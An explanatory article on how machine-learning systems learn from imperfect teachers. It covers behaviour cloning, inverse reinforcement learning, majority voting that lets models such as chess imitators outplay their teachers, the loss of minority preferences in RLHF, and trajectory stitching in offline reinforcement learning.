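# Learning from imperfect demonstrations: can a model learn objectives its teachers never stated?

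## What a learner can take from an imperfect teacher

Learning from demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of a teacher doing it. The teacher may be a person, an older program or another model. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for this approach: showing a task can be easier and safer than writing its goal as a formula or letting a robot learn by trial and error. They also warn that the approach may work poorly when the expert is suboptimal or inconsistent. Most teachers are at least one of these, because they make mistakes and care about things that nobody put into the instructions.

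Suppose a delivery driver is told only to deliver quickly. The busy road to the customer takes 10 minutes and the quiet one takes 12, but the driver often takes the quiet one. The driver may misjudge the times, may be following a habit from years when the busy road was slower, or may think the busy road is dangerous and give up two minutes to avoid it. The trip records look the same in every case, so a program that learns from them needs other information to identify the reason, or has to learn without identifying it.

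Each recorded trip is a demonstration: a sequence of situations, or states, with the action the driver took in each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at this junction, take the quiet road seven times in ten". A reward function assigns a number to states or actions according to how good they are, and a good policy collects a large total. Behaviour is suboptimal when it scores below the best achievable on a given objective. If the reward is minus one point per minute, the quiet road is suboptimal by two points, but it may be the best road if the reward also subtracts points for heavy traffic. Calling the driver's choice suboptimal therefore assumes something about what the driver wanted.

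### Copying the behaviour or estimating the reason for it

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the teacher's actions from recorded pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the teacher took there. The programmer chooses a form for the policy, such as a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and training adjusts θ until the policy gives high probability to what the teacher did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the standard quantity to minimise as the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in state s. The method outputs only a policy. If the driver took the quiet road on 7 trips out of 10, the negative log-likelihood is smallest when the policy gives that road a probability of 0.7, whatever the driver's reason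 was.

Cloning has another weakness, which would remain even with a flawless teacher. Training covers only the states the teacher visited. A cloned policy's small errors lead it to states missing from the records, where it does worse, so the errors compound. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAGGER, in which the learner acts, the teacher gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the data. This extends the data to the missing states, but the teacher's corrections carry the same misjudgements and unstated preferences as the original trips.

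Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and estimates the reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. It needs more input than cloning does. Besides the demonstrations, it typically needs a model or simulator of how actions change the state, and an assumption about how the teacher's choices depend on reward. For the driver, the programmer might write the reward of a road as minus its minutes, minus a penalty w if the traffic is heavy, and use the procedure to fit w. The procedure starts with a trial value of w, computes how someone with that reward would drive, compares the result with the records and adjusts w. A planner or a reinforcement-learning algorithm then turns the fitted reward function into a policy. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, describe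 a similar real problem, in which recordings of cars on freeway entry ramps could be used to infer how a typical driver weighs safety against speed in a difficult merge.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because most of its algorithms solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem at every adjustment, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) points out. *SPLASH!* (2025), a paper on learning long tasks from flawed demonstrations, explains the attraction: cloning models what the demonstrator does, while an estimated reward can capture what the demonstrator intended. Optimising that reward may produce better behaviour than any demonstration contains. A reward also transfers more easily to new destinations, since a w that is right for one customer's address is probably right for the next. The Google Maps researchers preferred to learn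 a reward for this reason.

However, many rewards explain the same behaviour. If the driver always took the quiet road and never erred, any w above 2 would explain those choices. So would a reward of zero everywhere, since it makes all routes equally good.

Researchers knew of this difficulty from the start. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria could lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman posed the classical inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied the method to people doing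 manual tracking tasks. They warned that a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one, and noted that operators with different strategies may be using different methods or pursuing different goals. They also had to decide what to count as a mistake, and left the operator's reaction lag out of the calculation because they assumed it was inadvertent. Some of the fitted indices still had negative weights, as if the operators had wanted more error. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the question into reinforcement learning, called the surplus of rewards that fit "degeneracy", and suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from its alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write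 down how the various desiderata trade off. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm may never find the expert's reward function, but its policy scores close to the expert on that function.

Ng and Russell stated their problem for a teacher who behaves optimally. A driver who takes the quiet road seven times in ten does not fit, unless the two roads happen to be exactly equal in reward. The usual repair is to suppose that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better options more often, but not always:

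P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β (beta) measures the teacher's reliability. At zero the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the teacher comes closer to picking the best option every time. Given two options whose expected rewards differ by one point, a teacher with a β of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 3 does so about 95% of the time. When β is above zero, larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones, which seems roughly right for people.

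*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, and assuming as little as possible beyond that (technically, maximising entropy). The result is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each amount of shortfall. This justifies the formula as a default when one knows nothing else about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative family, random-utility models, in which a person always takes the option that looks best, but random disturbances shift how good each one looks. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods simplify further by using one fixed β for all the data, so they treat a tired evening trip as exactly as reliable as a morning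 one. The formula also does not by itself describe someone who is still learning the roads. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats it as a model of a person who cannot quite optimise, and adds a separate assumption to cover the learning.

### What "better than the teacher" can mean

A learner may beat its teacher on a known measure, such as minutes per delivery, recover an aim that the teacher never stated, or serve that aim better than the teacher did. People easily confuse these outcomes, and the example of the two roads shows how much they differ. Suppose that the driver does care about safety and takes the quiet road on 7 trips out of 10, but ends up on the busy road on the other 3 through inattention. The average trip then takes 11.4 minutes.

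A program that always takes the busy road averages 10 minutes a trip. It is faster than the driver, but it contains nothing about safety and puts the van in heavy traffic on every trip, compared with three in ten for the driver. A second program might correctly estimate how many minutes the driver would give up to avoid traffic, but still reproduce the driver's 7-to-3 mixture because nobody connected the estimate to a planner. It has recovered the driver's aim, but the deliveries are no quicker or safer than before. A simpler program copies the driver's most frequent choice and takes the quiet road every time. It serves the driver's aim better than the driver does, although its 12-minute trips are slower than the driver's average and it holds no estimate of any aim. It would also take the quiet road every time if the driver had favored that road only out of habit.

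The technical literature also distinguishes some of these. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how closely the learned behaviour matches the expert's separately from the error in the estimated reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward in settings where cloning the demonstrator is impossible. Some of the methods it discusses do this with working rewards that differ from the true one and do not even explain what the demonstrator did. A good score is thus weak evidence that training has recovered what the teacher wanted. The score is easy to check, but an unstated aim is much harder to check because the records contain nothing to compare it with. Experimenters can avoid this problem by simulating a teacher whose aim they chose.

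### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

How much a learner can gain depends on the kind of errors its teachers make. Independent errors differ from teacher to teacher or from occasion to occasion. For example, one driver misreads a sign and another misses a turn. Over enough trips, such errors cancel out. Systematic errors are ones that most teachers make in the same way. If every driver at the depot relies on the same outdated travel time for the busy road, ten thousand trips will contain the same mistake as ten, and the extra data will only make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

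The Boltzmann formula allows only for random errors, so a learner that uses it tends to mistake a systematic error for a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a grid world, a board of squares on which a simulated person walks towards rewards, with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks no more than four steps ahead, sees only the bottom reward and goes there. A procedure that assumes Boltzmann noise wrongly concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller to the person than the top one. In tests on randomly generated environments and a simulated car, using the wrong model of the person's systematic error harmed the inference far more than the type of error did, which is encouraging only if someone can supply the right model.

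A demonstration can be imperfect even when the teacher makes no mistakes. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a noisy teacher from a competent one who has to work through a poor interface. In the experiment, the demonstrator steered a robot arm with a joystick that controls one axis at a time, so every demonstration was a string of slow, separate movements, although the arm can move along all its axes at once. More demonstrations would not help, because they would all have the same limitation. A cloned policy reproduced the slowness, taking 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while the paper's own method took 12 seconds.

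Their method ignores the demonstrator's actions and looks only at the states. It learns to estimate how close each state is to the goal from how long before the end of a demonstration that state occurred. It then rewards the robot for getting closer and lets it practise in simulation with its full range of movement. For states that no demonstrator visited, it interpolates between more familiar states on the robot's own path. Li and colleagues note that this depends on the task having a definite end state. The method also assumes that the demonstrator has no good reason to move slowly. Someone carrying a full glass of water moves slowly to avoid spilling it, but a reward for progress alone would push the robot to hurry. The delivery driver's van can limit the driver's choices as the joystick limits the demonstrator's. If the van is too tall for a bridge on the busy road, the driver takes the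 quiet road every time, and the records seem to show a firm preference for it.

Several of these imperfections can occur in one teacher. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, recorded an expert pilot flying a remote-controlled helicopter through flips, rolls and a complete airshow. The flights were all imperfect, but in different ways, and the researchers treated each as a noisy copy of a path that the pilot intended but never quite flew. Simply averaging the recordings would not have recovered this path, because the flights ran at different speeds and an average of several flyable paths may itself be impossible to fly. Instead, the algorithm first lines up matching moments, then models each recorded point as the intended point plus drift plus random noise, while requiring the intended path to obey a model of the helicopter's dynamics. Drift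 has a separate term because it persists within a flight, as when a helicopter that has wandered east stays east for a while, whereas random noise cancels across flights. The researchers also included the pilot's knowledge of the manoeuvres, such as the fact that the helicopter should stay in one place during a flip.

The computer then flew the inferred paths better than the pilot had. In the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers had failed repeatedly to fly it with a hand-written path, but the inferred path worked on the first try. The learner could recover an aim that nobody had managed to write down because the pilot's errors varied from flight to flight. If the pilot had erred in the same direction every time, the learner would have treated the error as part of the intended path, unless the advice about the manoeuvre contradicted it.

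## Averaging out errors and pooling the knowledge of many teachers

The helicopter researchers needed an explicit model of how the pilot's flights went wrong. A program can sometimes get a similar benefit with much less design by learning to predict what many teachers would do, then acting on their most common choice. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the case in which such a program outperforms everyone it learned from, works out when this can happen, and tests the idea on chess.

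### Why a perfect copy cannot win

Their setting has k teachers, whom they call experts. An input x could be a question or a chess position, and an output y an answer or a move. Teacher i responds to x with y with probability fᵢ(y | x). A reward r(x, y) measures how good the response is, and R(fᵢ) is the reward that teacher i collects on average over the test inputs. The learner sees inputs and responses but never the reward, and behaviour cloning gives it a policy f̂. Transcendence is the condition

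R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), taking the maximum over all k teachers

The definition requires the learner's expected reward to exceed that of the best single teacher, not just that of the average teacher. It concerns only a known measure, not the teachers' unstated aims.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every teacher is equally likely to have answered each input. They also give the learner unlimited data and let it represent any policy at all. Under these assumptions cloning reproduces the mixture of teachers exactly:

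f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the learner's score is the plain average of the teachers' scores and cannot exceed the best teacher's. If three teachers score 50, 60 and 70, the perfect copy scores 60. More data or a bigger network would not raise that score, because the argument already assumes unlimited data and network size.

However, a model that has assigned probabilities to possible answers still needs a way to choose one. The basic method, sampling, draws an answer at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called the temperature, written τ, changes the odds, usually by raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier answers more strongly, and near zero the model almost always gives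 its most likely answer. If the model copies many teachers, this is the answer with the most support among them, so low-temperature sampling works like a vote. Researchers usually call it a majority vote, although the winner needs only more support than any other answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low enough temperatures beats the best teacher if and only if always giving the most likely answer does. Whether low-temperature sampling beats the best teacher therefore depends on how often the most popular answer is right.

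### An example with five options

Suppose a question has five options, and each teacher picks the right one with probability 0.40 and each of the four wrong ones with probability 0.15. A model that learns these probabilities is right 40% of the time, as its teachers are, if it samples from them, but always right if it gives the most likely answer. Although the teachers are usually wrong, their errors are spread over four options, so the right option is still their most common choice.

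Now suppose the teachers share an error. They pick one particular wrong option with probability 0.45, the right one with probability 0.40, and the other three with probability 0.05 each. Sampling is still right 40% of the time, but the most likely answer is now always wrong.

| Temperature | Right answers when errors scatter | Right answers when one error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
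| 0.5 | 64% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

With the shared error, lowering the temperature moderately helps slightly, because it makes the three rare mistakes less likely before the common one dominates. Lowering it further only reduces accuracy. This decline can't be detected from the model's output, since the model settles firmly on one answer in both cases. As with any systematic error, more data from the same teachers would not help.

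Zhang and colleagues show that a single teacher is enough if that teacher knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, because a low temperature removes the random choices. The inattentive driver, who means to take the quiet road but ends up on the busy one three times in ten, is an example.

A vote among several teachers can also combine what each of them knows. Suppose ten teachers each know a different tenth of the questions and guess among five options on the rest. Each of them scores 28%. Averaged over the ten teachers, the right answer to any question has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong answer 0.18, so the vote, which picks the most probable answer, is always right. Voting works even when every teacher makes a mistake more often than the right move, provided their mistakes differ. If two teachers each play the right move 45% of the time and a different wrong move 55% of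 the time, the right move has a probability of 0.45 in the mixture and each mistake only 0.275.

### Chess players with a rating cap

Chess programs had been stronger than any human for nearly twenty years when Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment, so it was interesting mainly for where its models' skill came from. They used about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. A chess rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and the researchers used ratings to limit how skilled the teachers were. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. These ratings are modest, since the mean on Lichess was 1525 around 2020 and only 5% of players were below 1000.

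The models, called ChessFormer, were transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) with 50 million parameters. They learned to predict the next character in game transcripts. The transcripts gave the moves and the result but no ratings, and the models never received the rules or a picture of the board. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

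At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 was therefore more than 400 points better than its best teacher. The gain appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

The researchers then looked for the source of the gain in 100 games by the model capped at 1000. At each position, they used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare the model's low-temperature move with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions and very little in many others. The low-temperature move matched Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. These results fit the idea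 that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that human experts could not. The move that wins the vote is one that many players already choose. Two smaller tests outside chess support the mechanism but do not extend it. In a simulation, five teachers labelled data with differently distorted versions of a true rule, and the learner beat the best of them when the distortions were varied enough and the temperature was low. Several language models also answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures, although this test did not compare them with the people whose writing they had learned from.

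### Why the gain stopped at 1500

The researchers attributed the third model's failure to a lack of diversity among its teachers. They measured diversity by entropy, which is high when players in the same position choose many different moves and low when they mostly choose the same one. They used the number of legal moves to scale it from zero to one. In samples of a million games for each rating cap, entropy was highest with the cap at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy one rated 2000.

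This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to three datasets. The measure also covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique. Entropy also counts a choice between two good moves as diversity, although this kind of diversity doesn't improve the result of a vote.

The learner's own mistakes could also explain the failure. The theory assumes that the learner copies its teachers perfectly, which a small network playing blindfold does not do. If such a network tops out at about 1500, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 should end up at roughly the same level, as they did, and the third should get stuck.

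Other chess systems give this explanation some support. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a larger model called Allie on 91 million games. Allie takes the players' ratings as input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or a grandmaster. When set to play like someone rated 2500 and always make the most likely move, it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated 2500. It lost pieces in ways that strong players do not, so those errors cannot come from a vote among strong players. When it could search through possible continuations, for longer where a human would think longer, it performed at 2528. *Chessformer* (2026), a separate project despite its name, reports that enlarging the network improves the imitation of strong play several times more than that of weak play. Strong moves seem to be harder to copy, which would leave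 less to gain from voting. This evidence doesn't settle why the 2024 model failed, since nobody has varied the diversity of the teachers while holding their strength constant.

### What the Maia models showed

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) had already come across the same effect in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, while trying to build a program that plays like a human of a given level. They trained nine networks called Maia, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Given a board position, Maia plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, without any search, which amounts to a temperature of zero.

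Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the level of its teachers. They compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of players rated 1100, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out.

It is less clear how far above its teachers Maia plays. Lichess showed the 1100 version with a rating of 1582 in a slow game. In the Allie experiments, which used fast games, the Maia closest to each opponent's level performed at 1251 against players rated 1100, and at 2138 against players rated 2500, who faced the 1900 version. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a hobbyist's test on 20,552 chess puzzles, found almost no difference between the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions. The hobbyist also noticed that the 1100 and 1900 versions had Lichess ratings within 200 points of each other, although their teachers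 were 800 points apart. By those ratings, Maia's advantage over its teachers shrinks a lot as the teachers improve, but the Allie figures show no such decline. The opponents and time limits differed too much to give one figure for the gain, but the evidence that the weakest Maia beats its teachers is fairly good.

Maia still makes many human mistakes because many players share some of them. When a person makes a serious blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the Maia models predict people will stop playing at a rating of about 1500. Below that rating the wrong move is the most popular, so a vote among such players would choose it, however many took part. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that a network could often predict from the board alone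 where people go wrong. For positions that had come up more than ten times, it predicted whether over a tenth of the players had blundered, with 76.9% accuracy on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Chess errors are therefore partly scattered and partly shared, and voting removes only the scattered ones.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Shared errors need not stop a model from outperforming its teachers if the people who make them tend to keep quiet. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform its teachers. Denoising averages out individual errors, as voting does. Selection relies on the teachers who know the subject, and generalisation combines what different teachers know to answer a question that none of them could.

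They tested all three on an invented world of about 54,500 facts linking 25,000 people, places and things. Because the names were made up, a language model could not have seen the facts before. Each simulated teacher had its own version of this world, with some facts replaced by false ones, and wrote short paragraphs about it in simple sentences. The researchers trained a model on these paragraphs and then asked it to complete the true facts.

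In the denoising experiment, each teacher knew a random subset of the facts and made errors independently of the others. With 100 teachers who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the teachers' 20%. The gain is this large because, on a typical fact, about 20 teachers agree on the truth while the other 80 scatter across many wrong names. Real people who don't know an answer rarely guess so evenly.

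Selection drops the assumption that every teacher is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer correctly in their own field and always wrongly in the other's. On a test with half its questions from each field, each scores 50%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the training text about law and the cryptographer wrote 90% of the text about cryptography, a model that imitates this text exactly is right 90% of the time, even without lowering the temperature. The averaging argument no longer applies because the teachers' weights now change with the question.

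For two teachers a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if an exact copy is to beat both:

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here rₓ(a) is the reward teacher a can expect on input x, g(a | x) is the probability that an example of x in the data came from teacher a, and E is the average over test inputs. On average, the teacher who is better at a question must also supply more of the examples of it. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.8 for both kinds of question. The copy beats a only if b's better answers have enough weight, and beats b only if a's do. Adding these two inequalities gives the condition.

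The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better than the cryptographer at everything and also wrote more about everything, the average would be positive, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers could only pull the copy below the lawyer's level.

The researchers divided the invented world into 5,000 fields and varied each teacher's accuracy from field to field, with each teacher knowing only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. A parameter α controlled how closely teachers kept to what they knew. A teacher with accuracy s in a field wrote down each fact there with probability αs + (1 − α). A teacher who knew nothing about a field wrote nothing about it when α was 1, but wrote incorrect versions of about a fifth of its facts when α was 0.8. With enough teachers, the model's accuracy came close to 100% even when each teacher knew only 1% of the facts, and it rose with α.

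Abreu and colleagues present selection as the answer to misconceptions that non-experts share. But as they describe the experiment, the false facts still came from random substitution, so it tests specialisation more directly than it tests shared misconceptions. Outside the laboratory, selection also requires that people who are wrong about something talk about it less than people who are right, and there is no general reason to expect this when a misconception is popular.

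A learner can also try to estimate each demonstrator's competence instead of giving the most weight to whoever supplies the most demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) tried this on Lichess endgames. Its policy lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for plain cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Estimating expertise helped, although all of these results are terrible because the learner did not know the rules.

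Generalisation is harder. Abreu and colleagues gave each teacher knowledge of a single field, then tested the model on questions that required one fact from each of two fields, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. No teacher knew both facts needed for a test question. The model had learned nearly all the single facts and had seen 80,000 worked examples of other questions, for which one teacher did know both. Without writing down the intermediate step, it answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the result to 37%, but rewording the worked examples made no difference.

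Their explanation is that combining facts can be simpler than memorising answers. A model could store each two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts and look up one after the other. A learner that prefers the simplest solution should learn to combine facts once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount that accounts for the added complexity of the extra step. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts. Unless that fixed amount was large, the condition was met but the model still failed on about two thirds of the questions, so a preference for simplicity had at best a weak influence on this network.

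Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate name (the screenwriter's) before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because each step is now a question that some teacher could answer. In tasks that involve a series of actions, a learner can similarly join good stretches of different teachers' trajectories. The three categories do not cover learners that bring their own knowledge, such as a strong model trained on a weaker one's labels, or learners that discover something no combination of their teachers' knowledge contains.

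### What happens to a minority's preferences

A vote treats an uncommon choice the same way whatever the reason for it. Suppose 70 of a depot's 100 drivers take the busy road, and 30 take the quiet one because they consider the busy road dangerous. A model that learned from all of them and samples from what it learned sends three vans in ten by the quiet road. At a temperature near zero, it sends none. The same would happen if the 30 had misread a sign, although removing their choice would then be an improvement. Because the vote depends only on the number of drivers, it can't preserve a safety concern while filtering out a mistake.

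Whether a model learns a choice depends on how common that choice is within a situation the model can recognise. Suppose every driver takes the quiet road on icy mornings, which make up one trip in twenty. If the records include the weather, the quiet road is the only choice recorded for those mornings, and the model will take it at any sampling temperature. If the records leave out the weather, the drivers' concern about ice looks like a 5% deviation across all trips, and averaging removes it.

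The standard way of training chatbots on human preferences has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward function is fitted to their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the best policy under this scheme when raters disagree. If a share p of the raters prefers answer y to the alternative, then

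π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/λ)

where π₀ is the earlier model and λ is the strength of the penalty. This is the temperature formula again, applied to the raters. Developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the earlier model was indifferent and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

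Slocum and colleagues propose a method that separates the penalty's two effects, which are keeping the model close to its earlier version and keeping its answers varied. With the right setting, the answers appear in proportion to the raters' preferences. In practice, their method worked best between that setting and standard training. They suggest that rating errors may be one reason, since overweighting the majority removes random errors, as a vote does. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was noise. Developers who want to keep minority preferences would therefore have to keep some of the noise too.

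*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the earlier model can also exclude an answer, because an answer to which it gives zero probability still has zero probability after training, however many raters prefer it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that the problem begins before the chatbot is trained, because a single reward function fitted to two groups with conflicting preferences follows the larger group's.

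In many datasets the vote takes place even earlier, when several people label an item and the developers keep only the most common label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey, criticises this practice for treating disagreement as noise in tasks such as judging safety, where there may be no single correct answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied the practice using about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. On disputed posts, roughly 70% of a trained model's predictions matched the majority label, and only about 30% matched any annotator in the minority. Training on the proportions of labels instead of the majority label barely changed this, because a classifier still outputs only its most probable label, which has much the same effect as a majority vote.

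Some of that disagreement seems to come from different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than from carelessness. The annotators marked the words that justified their labels, and when two disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had usually marked much the same words. This suggests that they read the post in the same way. But as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, with only three annotators per post, a single dissenting label could still be a mistake.

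A majority vote can remove minority concerns as well as mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. They fitted simple, readable rules to the ratings of different demographic groups and compared them with rules fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn those concerns. Some annotators had also misread the task, marking a reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the instructions asked them to judge only the reply. Keeping every minority label would have preserved these mistakes along with the concerns.

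## Building better solutions from parts of worse ones

Voting settles one decision at a time and can only pick a popular choice. When a task takes a series of decisions, a learner can also combine good parts of different demonstrations, even if every demonstration is poor as a whole. Researchers call this trajectory stitching, where a trajectory is the record of one full attempt. Unlike voting, stitching needs a score for each step, or at least for each attempt.

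### Joining two slow trips into a fast one

Suppose two drivers go from a depot A to a customer C by way of a junction B. Each leg has a quick road that takes 5 minutes and a slow one that takes 12. Ann takes the quick road to B and the slow road on to C, while Bob takes the slow road first and then the quick one. Both trips take 17 minutes. The best route uses both quick roads and takes 10 minutes, but neither driver has taken it.

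A cloned policy that looks only at the van's position picks each road with probability one half. It drives the 10-minute route on a quarter of its trips and the 24-minute route on another quarter, so it averages 17 minutes, like its teachers. A policy that also considers how the van got to B never finds the best route, because it learns that drivers who arrive by the quick road leave by the slow one. Keeping only the fastest trips does not help, since the two trips take equally long. Lowering the temperature does not help either, because the demonstrations are evenly split on both legs. If a third driver, Carl, takes the slow road on both legs, the slow road becomes the majority choice on each, and the low-temperature policy takes 24 minutes every time.

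A learner that estimates values can find the 10-minute route. Let the reward again be minus one point per minute, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward as before, but now assuming the best possible choices after action a. The learner starts with every Q at zero and repeatedly applies an update called the Bellman backup:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. In this example each road leads to only one place, so the sum has a single term.

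| Choice | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, quick road | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| A to B, slow road | 0 | −12 | −17 |
| B to C, quick road | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| B to C, slow road | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The first pass gives the value of each road by itself. The second adds the value of the best road out of B, whoever drove it, to the value of each road into B. For Ann's road to B, this gives −5 + max(−5, −12) = −10. The learner then takes the road with the highest value at each point, so it follows Ann's first leg and Bob's second. Carl's trips would not change any of these numbers, because they don't affect the maximum.

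### What the records must contain

Offline reinforcement learning applies this idea to a fixed set of records, without letting the learner try anything out. Combining trajectories works only if they meet somewhere, as Ann's and Bob's do at B. The state description must also include everything that matters later. If Ann's quick road is steep and leaves the van's battery almost empty, her van at B is not in the same state as Bob's, and a van following the combined route may run out of charge before it arrives.

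Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. One lucky night-time trip can make a slow road look fast, and a neural network may assign a high value to a road that nobody has driven. Conservative algorithms therefore subtract a penalty from the reward of any action that is rare in the records.

Finally, the methods in this section all need someone to supply a reward, in the form of a score, a test of whether the goal has been reached, or a label for success. A learner using them can beat its teachers on a stated objective, but it doesn't find an unstated one. Suppose Ann takes the slow road out of B because the quick one passes a school. The stitched route sends every van past the school, whereas a clone of Ann and Bob would send only half.

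### When stitching beats copying

In the early 2020s, experiments disagreed about whether offline reinforcement learning was worth using when the demonstrations were good. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out conditions under which each method should win. They considered tasks with a total reward of at most one, such as tasks that simply end in success or failure. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they showed that each method can keep its expected shortfall from the best possible score within these limits:

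Cloning: (C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

Offline reinforcement learning: √(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N

H is the horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all actions in all states, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often that action and state appear together in the records. If the records come from the best policy, C is 1. For Ann and Bob, C is 2 because the best policy uses each quick road twice as often as they do.

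The first term for cloning does not contain N, so more data from the same imperfect teachers does not reduce it. Both terms for offline reinforcement learning shrink towards zero as the data grows, provided the records contain every action the best policy takes.

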